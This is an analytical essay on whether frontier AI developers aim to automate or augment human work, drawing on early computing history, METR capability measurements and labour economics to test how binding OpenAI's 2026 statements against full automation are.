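# Full Automation or Augmentation: What Frontier AI Developers Say They Are Building, and Whether It Binds Them

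## Automation, augmentation and the companies building frontier AI

Automation means that AI does a task that a person would otherwise do. Augmentation means that AI increases what a person can do while that person still takes part in the work. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have described their purpose in both ways, sometimes in the same document. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published a plan for the company's future, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). It states that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and lists an automated AI researcher first among its three main goals.

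The goal is hard to reconcile with the sentence. AI research is difficult work that OpenAI pays its own staff to do, and a system able to do most of it could presumably do much other skilled work too. The two may be consistent, depending on what "everything" leaves out. Or the sentence may express a hope while the goal describes the engineering. Much depends on what the words mean and on how much a developer's aim matters once other people have the product.

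### The terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the highest capability available. On its own, a model turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. To make an agent, engineers add software that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the result of each step back to it. The agent can then carry out multi-step tasks by itself.

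A task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays a person to do. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022), an economist's essay against building machines merely to imitate people, uses the example of a radiologist. AI may read mammograms better than the radiologist, but a standard American database of occupations lists twenty-six other tasks under the job, including comforting worried patients and coordinating care with other doctors. A hospital that has AI read its mammograms has automated one task but not the job, and it may well have augmented the radiologist, who now has more time for patients. So people who say that AI automates radiology and people who say that it helps radiologists can be describing the same system.

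Full automation, as an aim or a state, means that AI can do all economically valuable work without people, and does it. A company could want AI to have that ability without wanting it to do all the work. The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, mostly concerns the ability. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describe the vision behind AGI as systems that can autonomously do everything a human can do, and they think this vision dominates Silicon Valley. Both want more effort to go into augmentation, so they are describing a view they oppose.

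### Two aims from the early 1960s

In 1960, computers were expensive and solved problems that people had already worked out how to solve. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, asked readers to imagine a commander using one to direct a battle. The commander would formulate the problem today and spend tomorrow with a programmer. The battle would be long over by next week, when the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer.

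J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had turned to computing, wanted a much closer partnership, in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work in between. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which he admitted was an inadequate sample. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs that took seconds to understand.

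Licklider distinguished this partnership from partial automation. He observed that in some large control systems of the 1950s, the remaining human operators mostly did whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate, and he did not count these systems as symbiosis. The distinction is still useful because it shows that a person's presence in a system proves little about the designer's aim. The designer may have planned a role for that person, or may not have managed to automate that role yet.

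Licklider was also willing to grant that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future, and he proposed symbiosis for the meantime. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking by themselves from about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

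Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set no such term. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it, and he expected improvements to continue for as long as the sciences behind them did. His definition covers doing familiar things faster as well as solving problems that had seemed insoluble. (Brynjolfsson leans toward novelty: in Stanford HAI's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* (2022) he speaks of complementing people by enabling them to do new things.)

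Engelbart's example is an architect who works at a screen three feet across, with a computer as a "clerk". The architect tries out a building on a steep hillside. The computer draws the excavation, shows the view from the road, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every decision about the building. Engelbart counted language, working methods and training as means of augmentation, along with the machine, so he proposed to improve a trained person and the tools together. He wanted to begin with computer programming, which AI developers have since concentrated on.

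Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made the best-known early statement of the rival idea, a machine that can do any work a person can. *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965) reprinted his 1960 essay, which predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often quote the line as an example of early hype. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the passage and found that Simon then named the jobs people would keep: some manual work on rough ground, some kinds of unprogrammed problem-solving, and face-to-face services.

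Simon could hold both views because he reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reproduces his arithmetic. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at sums but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A firm will then employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand staff and more stenographers, even though computers are faster at both tasks. The ability to build thinking machines, Simon wrote, "says nothing of how we shall use them". When the economist Robert Heilbroner objected that automation threatened long-run unemployment, Simon replied in The New York Review of Books in May 1966 that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment.

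Simon therefore forecast the ability but denied that the outcome would follow. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, expected both. In 1959 Good supposed that a sufficiently good machine could work on designing a better one. There would be an "explosion", people would hand every problem of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work any more. This mechanism, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. It is why an automated AI researcher is a more consequential goal than an automated bookkeeper.

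Licklider's case for partnership is weaker today than Engelbart's in one respect, because it relied on a contrast between flexible people and computers that were fast, accurate and bound by their programming. That contrast weakens as machines become flexible, so anyone who still wants the partnership needs another reason for it.

### From answering questions to finishing work

For about sixty years, the choice between automating and augmenting office and laboratory work was largely theoretical, because no machine could do an open-ended piece of that work unaided. The first public version of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, did not change this, since it was of little use unless a person asked a question, judged the answer and acted on it. Agents removed the need for a person to take part, so developers no longer have that excuse for not taking a view on which aim to pursue.

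The most widely quoted measure of the change comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks as fast as they can, and then run each agent six times on every task. If *t* is the time that a task takes a human expert and *p* is the agent's chance of completing it, they fit a curve of the form

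log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

where *a* and *b* come from the agent's own results. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, so that log *t* = *a*/*b*. It is a length of human work. An agent with a horizon of eight hours does not run for eight hours, and on the tasks it completes it is typically several times faster than a person.

GPT-3.5, the model in that first version of ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 36 seconds. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had already reached about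 twelve hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She did not take the twelve-hour figure literally. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer tasks. Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

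Going from 36 seconds to a forty-hour week in four years is an increase of about 4,000 times, but the multiplier can mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the later gains more impressive than the earlier ones.

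A week-long horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a week of someone's job. At the 50 per cent mark the agent fails half the time, so a person or another system has to check the result. METR also cautions that its human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, whereas an established employee would be quicker. The tasks in its standard set come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and answers a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no program can apply.

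The November update partly tested that looser kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and reward has worked well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new line of research. For now, agents can finish long, well-specified tasks, and they are weakest at deciding what the work should be. Licklider deliberately gave that part to people. The question he raised about the control systems of the 1950s also applies to today's developers, who may mean to leave that part to people or may just not have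 automated it yet.

### What a developer decides

Whether AI replaces or augments workers may not depend on what OpenAI or Anthropic wants, because customers decide how to use the product. A law firm could use the same contract-drafting agent to dismiss half its junior lawyers or to take on twice the work with all of them. In Simon's economics, too, relative costs determine how work is divided between people and machines, whatever the inventor intended.

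But customers can only choose among the products that exist, and developers have already decided what to train for, measure and sell. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world in which open-source software had never existed, so developers had no public record of how programmers build a program step by step. Developers might then have trained coding agents to produce finished programs directly in machine code, which people cannot readily read. Programmers could have done little more than accept or reject the result. Today's agents instead write source code, which a programmer can inspect, correct and extend. Unger and Narayanan think engineers would have experienced the machine-code version as a replacement, whereas the existing version amplifies what they can do. This is conjecture, but it shows how two equally capable systems could leave very different amounts of work for a person to do.

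Measurement works in a similar way. They say the usual practice is to judge a system by its final output alone. Making the intermediate steps easier to follow then does not raise the score, so an engineer will sensibly spend the time on something else. METR's time horizon has the same property. It measures how well an agent does alone, so it would be the same whether people enjoyed working with the agent or could not work with it at all.

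A developer that sells only slow agents largely decides how customers will use them, even if those customers would rather take part in the work. Unger and Narayanan compare a slow agent to a colleague who leaves the room for twenty minutes whenever anyone asks a question. People can't converse with such a colleague, so at best they can hand over a whole task and wait for the result.

It is harder to say how much effect such choices have. An agent that can finish a week's work unaided is also valuable to someone who plans to supervise it closely, so much of the effort that goes into either automation or augmentation serves both. Unger and Narayanan attribute the preference for automation partly to economic incentives, which no single company controls, and Brynjolfsson told Stanford HAI that managers and entrepreneurs overemphasise automation, as technologists do. A developer's aim probably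 matters most when the developer uses the system itself, as OpenAI would with the automated AI researcher. OpenAI would build it, use it in its own laboratories and decide which parts of the research its own people kept.

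## How to tell augmentation from automation

Suppose a lawyer spends half her time on each client drafting documents, and an AI system takes over all the drafting. She uses the time she saves to serve twice as many clients. Like the AI that reads mammograms for a radiologist, the system has automated one task and augmented the person doing the job. Whether the country then needs more lawyers or fewer depends on how many new clients come forward once legal work is cheaper. If hardly any do, she gets her extra clients at the expense of other lawyers. An account of the whole economy would also have to include the people who can now afford a lawyer, and whatever work is found by lawyers who lose their jobs.

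The answer therefore depends on whether the question is about the task, the job, the occupation or the economy. For example, *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic usage data in which 52 per cent of tasks were augmenting, but that share does not determine the number of jobs.

It also matters which part of a job the AI takes over. In his lecture slides *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, Autor (2024) observes that automating the non-expert parts of a job can make the expert parts more valuable. He asks why computers displaced administrative assistants but not economists. Presumably, typing and filing only supported an economist's work but made up much of an assistant's. Drafting may likewise be support work for a senior lawyer who sells judgement, but most of what a junior lawyer can offer. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*,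 uses a theoretical model to show that a top job can survive while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears.

Augmentation and automation are also hard to tell apart when AI lets a novice do an expert's work. Suppose a clerk uses AI to prepare tax returns that used to need an accountant. The AI augments the clerk, but accountants now compete with every clerk who has the software. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, points out that employment in such a field may rise while wages fall, because the expertise is less scarce. Job counts would then suggest augmentation, while accountants' pay would suggest automation. And if the clerk only types in the figures and signs whatever comes back, the AI is doing the expert's task and he is delivering the result.

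One person who directs fifty agents is harder still to classify. In an eight-hour day she has less than ten minutes for each agent, so each one does its task almost entirely alone. But she still takes part, and she achieves far more than she could without them. Her day would look the same whether the agents replaced fifty employees she used to manage or did work that was previously too expensive for anyone to do. In the first case, only her augmented job remains of the original fifty-one, while in the second nobody has lost a job.

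How often the director can intervene is a better guide to her role. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, do it with AI, or leave it to AI as part of a "chain" of consecutive automated steps. The director can correct an agent's course when chains are short, but when they are very long she can do little except accept or reject the final output.

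Researchers who classify tasks in bulk need a rule for such cases, and their rules don't always match ordinary usage. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) sorts tasks by whether technology is more likely to substitute for people or augment them. Even where a person remains central to a task, its rubric counts the task as augmented only if the technology reduces the human labour in a substantial part of it. A tool that helped the lawyer write better contracts in the same number of hours would not qualify, though Engelbart would have thought it an obvious case of augmentation.

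### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Most economists who study automation now start from tasks and work up to the economy. In the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out in *Automation and New Tasks*, all the tasks in production lie on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, in order of how large an advantage people have over machines. Capital, which includes machines and software, does the tasks up to a threshold *I*. People do the tasks above it. Automation raises *I*. The creation of new tasks that people do better raises *N*. In the simplest version, where each task keeps a fixed share of total spending, labour's share of income is *N* − *I*, so

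wage bill = value added × (*N* − *I*)

The wage bill is everything employers pay for labour, and value added is the value of what they produce minus the cost of the materials and services they buy in.

Automation pushes the two terms on the right in opposite directions. Labour's share falls because machines take over some of the tasks people did (the displacement effect). Value added rises because production becomes cheaper, which increases demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). If labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, value added must grow by 20 per cent to keep the wage bill unchanged, and that growth is not guaranteed. New tasks, by contrast, raise both terms, because they make production more valuable and bring people back into it. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this return of labour the reinstatement effect.

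A mediocre technology can therefore be worse for workers than a brilliant one. The productivity effect depends on how much money a firm saves by using the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo's example of a "so-so technology" is automated customer service, which most people consider poor. It displaced human representatives but brought little gain in productivity to create demand for labour elsewhere. For the same reason, automation tends to help workers more where wages are high and labour is scarce.

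The model also shows that "augmentation" has at least two economic meanings. The lawyer with twice as many clients benefits from a productivity effect, but there is also a displacement effect because the AI now does her drafting. The new capabilities and products that Brynjolfsson hopes for are closer to new tasks. A developer could honestly claim to augment people in the first sense while doing nothing to create new tasks.

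In an economy with many industries, workers may also gain because activity moves from one industry to another, so automation's effect on one industry can differ from its effect on the whole economy. American agriculture mechanised rapidly in the mid-nineteenth century, and labour's share of its income fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870. Demand for labour in the whole economy still rose because production was moving into manufacturing, which used more labour. Labour's share of income in manufacturing grew from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890 as factories created new kinds of work.

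Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year, and reinstatement raised it by almost as much, 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 per cent. Productivity growth slowed as well, and growth in the wage bill per person fell from 2.5 to 1.33 per cent a year.

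These estimates are indirect, because the two economists did not observe machines taking over tasks. They looked for industries where labour's share of income had changed by more than wages and the cost of capital could explain. They attributed an unexplained fall to automation and an unexplained rise to new tasks. The method assumes competitive markets, so if firms in an industry had gained the power to charge more, it would have counted the resulting fall in labour's share as displacement.

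### Augmenting and automating inventions

A more direct approach is to look at the inventions themselves. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) defines an augmentation innovation as one that improves the capabilities, quality, variety or usefulness of an occupation's output, and an automation innovation as one that substitutes for the labour used to produce that output.

They needed one text describing each occupation's outputs and another describing its inputs. For outputs, they used the Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles, to which officials add new titles as people start to write them on their census forms. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. For inputs, they used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government reference work on what workers in each job do. They converted these texts, and every US utility patent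 issued from 1920 to 2018, into lists of numbers, using a method that gives words with related meanings similar numbers. For each decade, they kept the closest 15 per cent of matches between patents and occupations, and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the job title "fingernail technician", so it counted as augmentation. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers, so it counted as automation. A patent could count as both. One method of storing confidential information counted as augmentation for computer scientists and automation for billing clerks.

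Occupations with more augmentation patents also tended to have more automation patents, with a correlation of 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018. But the two measures had opposite relationships with employment. Ten per cent more augmentation raised an occupation's employment growth by about 0.36 per cent over a decade, and ten per cent more automation reduced it by about 0.42 per cent. If both measures only reflected how close an occupation was to new technology, these relationships should have been similar.

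Growing occupations might attract inventors, which would reverse the causation, so Autor and his colleagues used only the variation in patents that they could trace to breakthroughs two decades earlier. The plain correlations have the same signs but are smaller, at 0.14 and 0.10 per cent. Augmentation also predicted where new job titles would appear, but automation did not once they controlled for augmentation. They estimate that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in kinds of work added to the index of job titles since 1940.

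Since 1980, augmentation seems to have done less to raise employment, and automation more to reduce it. Before 1980, ten per cent more augmentation raised employment growth by about 0.52 per cent a decade, and afterwards by 0.28 per cent. The loss from automation rose from 0.28 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, to 0.51 per cent. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's results, which come from quite different data, though Autor and colleagues warn that their own measures are too new to settle whether automation has accelerated.

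The study is the best evidence that the distinction has consequences for employment, but it doesn't classify technologies the way AI developers usually do. It counts a patent as augmentation if the text resembles a job title, whether or not anybody works alongside the invention. It also compares occupations within the same industry, so its estimates would miss the effect of a technology that shrank or expanded every occupation in an industry equally.

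### When eight tasks out of ten are gone

How many people an occupation employs depends heavily on how its customers respond to price. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, and AI takes over eight of them at no cost. A worker now needs two hours for work that used to take ten, so output per worker rises fivefold. If the price follows labour cost, it drops to a fifth.

The effect on sales depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If *e* is constant, a price one-fifth as high multiplies sales by 5^*e*. Each worker produces five times as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of

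5^*e* / 5 = 5^(*e* − 1)

At *e* = 0.5, employment falls to 0.45 of its earlier level. At *e* = 1 it stays the same, and at *e* = 1.5 it grows to 2.24 times what it was. The same reasoning gives the results for other numbers of automated tasks:

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Employment at *e* = 0.5 | Employment at *e* = 1 | Employment at *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 2 times | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
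| 8 of 10 | 5 times | 0.45 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 9 of 10 | 10 times | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 10 of 10 | no workers needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most for full automation. When demand is elastic, each step towards full automation creates jobs until the final step, which removes them all. At that point AI also does the last two tasks, so extra demand no longer requires any workers. Rising employment in a partly automated occupation is therefore no evidence about what full automation would do to it.

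The arithmetic assumes that wages stay the same, AI is free, and labour is the only cost, so competition passes the whole saving on to customers. It also assumes that workers can spend all the time they save on the remaining tasks, that the product doesn't change, and that demand responds at the same rate throughout a very large fall in price.

Dropping one of these assumptions can reverse the result. If AI does its eight tasks for a quarter of what people cost, something that used to take ten hours' wages now costs two hours' wages plus the equivalent of two more for the AI. The price falls by a factor of only 2.5, though each worker still produces five times as much. At *e* = 1.5, sales rise 3.95 times and employment falls to 0.79 of its earlier level. This is an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so technology, because the displacement is the same as before but the saving that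 was supposed to compensate for it is smaller.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for positions. It also finds job losses at an elasticity of 1.5, with unemployment rising by 7.2 percentage points, more because firms hire less than because they dismiss workers. At an elasticity of 4, unemployment rises by only 0.7 points. AI does about a third of the work in both cases, so the difference is whether firms grow enough to keep their human workers as well.

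Demand doesn't stay elastic forever, either. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. At first, automation made their products cheap enough for many more people to buy. Employment grew strongly during many decades of very rapid productivity growth, as Bessen notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Later, customers had most of what they wanted, and further automation cut jobs. The same technology could therefore have augmented workers in 1900 and destroyed jobs in 1980, even if its designers' intentions hadn't changed.

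Automation can also change the value of the remaining tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers jobs in which poor work on any one task lowers the value of the whole. Workers whose routine tasks are automated can concentrate on the others, and labour income can rise because those tasks now limit the quality of the whole. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts that add up automatable tasks will overstate displacement in such jobs. Their argument also depends on some tasks remaining for workers.

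### Uplift and synergy

Whether a person is worth keeping in the work is a question about performance, and two measures help to answer it. Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than without it. Synergy is how much better the person and the AI do together than the better of the two does alone. Suppose that a person working alone scores 60 on some test of quality, the AI alone scores 80, and the two together score 76:

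uplift = 76 − 60 = 16

synergy = 76 − 80 = −4

The person has good reason to be pleased with the product, but their employer would get better work from the AI alone, perhaps because the person sometimes overrules the AI when it is right. Both numbers come from the same afternoon's work, and a company can truthfully advertise the 16.

Uplift can grow without strengthening the case for keeping the person. If a new model scores 95 alone and 90 with the same person, uplift has risen to 30 but synergy has fallen to −5. The clerk who signs whatever the software produces is an extreme case. His results are exactly as good as the AI's alone, so synergy is zero despite enormous uplift. The kind of partnership Licklider wanted requires positive synergy, as there would be if the AI scored 50 alone and the pair scored 70.

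Kulveit and colleagues want developers to evaluate people and AI as teams, and they consider both uplift and synergy. Their central question, how much more effectively a person can reach a goal with AI, concerns uplift. They also ask whether a team can do something that neither member could do alone. That question concerns synergy, which many experiments on human–AI teams also measure. They rightly propose recording the time and resources a team spends as well as the quality of its work. A synergy of 4 points may not justify the person's salary, but a hospital might keep a doctor involved despite a synergy of −4, because someone has to answer for the decision.

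### One person's automation is another's augmentation

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) doubt this section's assumption that it is useful for developers to distinguish augmentation from automation. They argue that a tool that automates one person's task can augment someone else, so the engineer's aim is a poor guide to who gains and who loses.

Their model has two tasks, and making a product takes equal amounts of each. Anybody can do task 2, but only a few skilled workers can do task 1 well enough to be worth hiring. Before AI, firms hire only the skilled workers, who do both tasks, and everyone else gets by in self-employment. When an AI automates task 1, firms no longer need the rare skill and can hire anyone to do task 2.

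This could help most workers, as some illustrative numbers show. A skilled worker who does both tasks produces 1 unit a day and can earn at most 1. There are two unskilled workers for every skilled one, and each earns 0.6 in self-employment. Once AI does task 1, any worker can spend the whole day on task 2 and get through enough of it for 2 units. Suppose dividing the work between person and machine wastes 40 per cent of this, and the AI costs a quarter of what is left. That leaves 0.9 per worker, which is what everybody earns if firms have to compete for workers. Skilled workers then lose up to a tenth of their pay, while unskilled workers earn 50 per cent more. For each skilled worker, total pay in the industry rises from at most 1 to 2.7, because the two unskilled workers are now employed in it too.

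The result holds only if some people had been kept out of the work because they lacked the skill. If everyone already had it, using the AI would lower output per worker from 1 to 0.9, and firms would not adopt it. They could still threaten to adopt it to bargain wages down.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb illustrate their model with the real case of taxi driving. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps gave anyone with a phone the same ability. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but millions of people who could drive and didn't know the streets could now earn money by driving. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. Similarly, if AI took over diagnosis, a skill that sets doctors apart, the 760,000 American physicians and surgeons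 might be worse off, while some of the 3 million registered nurses could take on work that had been closed to them because they lacked that skill.

They also cite two augmenting technologies that helped well-educated workers most. The personal computer came out of Engelbart's tradition of augmentation, and the internet mostly did things that no person had done before. Computers also displaced many people in middle-income clerical and production jobs. If the aim is to reduce inequality, automating a rare and expensive skill may do more good than giving new powers to people who already have it.

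This is a strong objection to any developer that treats "augmentation" as a guarantee of good effects. The patent data partly support it, since a single patent can be both augmenting and automating. But the same data show that the two kinds of invention have had opposite average effects on the occupations exposed to them, so the categories are not arbitrary even though they overlap.

The best reply is that every helpful case has a task 2 that people still do. Digital maps created work for drivers because cars still needed drivers. Once a car drives itself, that task is automated too, and digital maps no longer augment any driver. The objection works against people who oppose automating any particular task, but it doesn't support a developer that aims to automate all of them, because there would be no workers left to augment.

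Developers also have some influence over whether a task 2 exists. In another of the paper's cases, AI suggests what call centre support workers should say. The least skilled workers improved substantially, while the most skilled gained little or nothing. The least skilled gained because the software showed them its suggestions and left them to talk to the customer. A developer could have built a system that answered customers directly, which would have automated the choice of response just as fully but left the workers with no role.

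Unger and Narayanan also propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in before they finish. To build them, developers would need records of how professionals reach their results, such as a lawyer's successive drafts. Unger and Narayanan admit that companies already collect such records to automate the same professions. White box agents make it possible for a person to participate, but a customer can still ignore what they show and take the finished product.

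Agrawal and his colleagues end by advising engineers to find the skills that earn outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from them. This advice would be pointless if developers had no influence over who gains. They reject the idea that a developer can secure a good result just by asking whether a machine imitates a person. They leave open whether their hopeful cases will be typical, and whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves.

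The distinction between augmentation and automation is still useful for describing the work itself. An outsider can observe whether a system does a task alone or with a person, and can measure uplift and synergy. A developer can decide how much of the process people see and can change, and whether to automate the remaining tasks, such as the last two out of ten. But even a product that augments people does not guarantee anyone's job or wage. Those depend on demand, how many other people have the skill, and who owns the AI. A developer can therefore keep a promise to augment people in its products, but it has much less control over how many people its customers employ.

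## What OpenAI means by not automating everything

OpenAI's statement that it does not want to automate everything rules out much less than it seems to. "Entirely automating everything" would mean that AI did all of every task, so people would only have to do part of one task to avoid that outcome. A world in which AI did 999 of every 1,000 tasks, and people did part of the remaining one, would be consistent with the statement.

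Altman and Pachocki presumably had more than that in mind. Around the sentence, they describe people who set direction, make tradeoffs and bring "values, taste, care, and responsibility to the work", which suggests that people would still take part in the work itself. (If "everything" also covered friendship, sport and bringing up children, the sentence would be compatible with a fully automated economy, because people could keep those and have no paid work.) But Altman and Pachocki don't say how many people would take part, or in how much of the work.

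OpenAI could do many things that look like breaches of the sentence but are consistent with it. It could sell an agent that replaces every worker in a call centre, or build a system that takes a research project from first idea to finished paper. It could even build AI that could do every job, as long as people went on doing some of them. The sentence also describes a future that OpenAI does not want, and a company can help bring about things it doesn't want, particularly when its competitors are working on them too.

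A plan to remove people from all work would contradict the passage. Letting an AI system choose OpenAI's research goals with nobody able to overrule it would also contradict the passage in spirit, because the passage leaves such choices to people. The case is less clear if the system draws up the research programme and a manager approves it each week. The manager would formally make the decision, but might approve whatever the system proposed.

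### Unfulfilling and dangerous

Altman and Pachocki object to full automation because it would be both unfulfilling and dangerous. A company could deal with either problem and ignore the other. The danger they describe is AI becoming "untethered" from people's goals. A few thousand competent supervisors with the power to stop the machines might be enough to prevent that, even if everyone else were idle. Fulfilment requires large numbers of people to have something worthwhile to do, but that could be gardening while AI ran the laboratories unsupervised.

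The long-term role they expect for people, "deciding what is worth doing", seems to answer both objections, since it keeps authority with people and gives them an occupation. But people could have that role whether employment fell or rose sharply. Suppose deciding takes one hour in every hundred that a research team now works, and AI does the other ninety-nine. By the same arithmetic as for the ten-task job, one job in ten would remain if the elasticity of demand were 0.5, and there would be ten times as many jobs as before if it were 1.5.

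Pachocki had already combined this role with a forecast of widespread automation. During an October 2025 livestream (OpenAI, 2025), a viewer asked when AI would cause massive job losses. Pachocki answered that many jobs would be automated "over the next years", and that a lack of integrations and interfaces held current models back from much intellectual work more than a lack of raw ability did. Altman then asked him how people would find meaning. Pachocki named three sources, none of which needs to be a job: "high level goal setting", which he expected to remain human, understanding more about the world, and new entertainment.

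People now decide what to research partly because machines choose research badly. Altman and Pachocki call deciding a long-term role for people, which implies that people would keep it even after machines became good at it. The reason would then have to be authority or accountability. They say that OpenAI's mission means not building systems that "replace human judgment about what matters". This is the closest the plan comes to a limit on automation, but an outsider would struggle to tell which judgements it protects.

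### What would make it a commitment

A company's account of the future can mix four kinds of statement. A preference is what the company would like to happen, a forecast is what it expects, and an aim is what it is trying to bring about. A commitment specifies an act or a limit precisely enough that an outsider can tell whether the company kept to it. Companies can call a statement a commitment even when it doesn't meet that standard. Altman and Pachocki write that their "first commitment" is to build AI in service of humanity, but OpenAI could claim to be doing that whatever it built.

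Five tests show how firmly a statement binds the company that makes it:

- It names an act or a limit.
- It has a trigger that outsiders can observe.
- It gives some body the responsibility for acting or checking.
- The company accepts a cost.
- A breach has a consequence.

A statement that fails the first test can't be a commitment. Passing the second makes a commitment possible to check, and passing the other three makes the company more likely to keep it. OpenAI could pass all five tests by promising, for example, that a named researcher will approve every AI-run experiment above a certain size, even if this slows the work, that an outside auditor will inspect the records each quarter, and that the project will stop for three months if the auditor finds an unapproved experiment.

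Nothing in the June plan comes close to that.

| Statement in the June plan | Kind | Tests it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely automating everything is not the future OpenAI wants | Preference | None |
| Full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous | Forecast | None |
| AI should help people pursue their goals | Preference | None |
| The human role becomes more important as AI improves | Forecast | None |
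| Deciding what is worth doing will be a key role for people | Forecast | None |
| Powerful systems must remain under human control | Aim | A limit, but no definition of control |
| OpenAI will build AI in service of humanity | Aim | None |
| AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028 | Forecast | None, since it has a date but no figure |
| Build an automated AI researcher | Aim | A named act |
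| Accelerate the economy and work to share the gains widely | Aim | None |
| Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI | Aim | A named act, but no date |
| An international organisation should make it possible to slow AI development | Preference | An act and a body, but the body does not exist and the trigger is "when needed" |

The proposal for an international organisation is the most concrete point about restraint, and it mainly concerns what governments and other companies should do. The sentence about automation meets none of the tests.

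OpenAI makes a more binding commitment than these in its Charter. It promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI thus commits to a specific act that would require a very large sacrifice, and it suggests a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause is still weak in places, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and would face no consequences if it kept competing. But the promise is specific enough that a reader can imagine what breaking it would look like.

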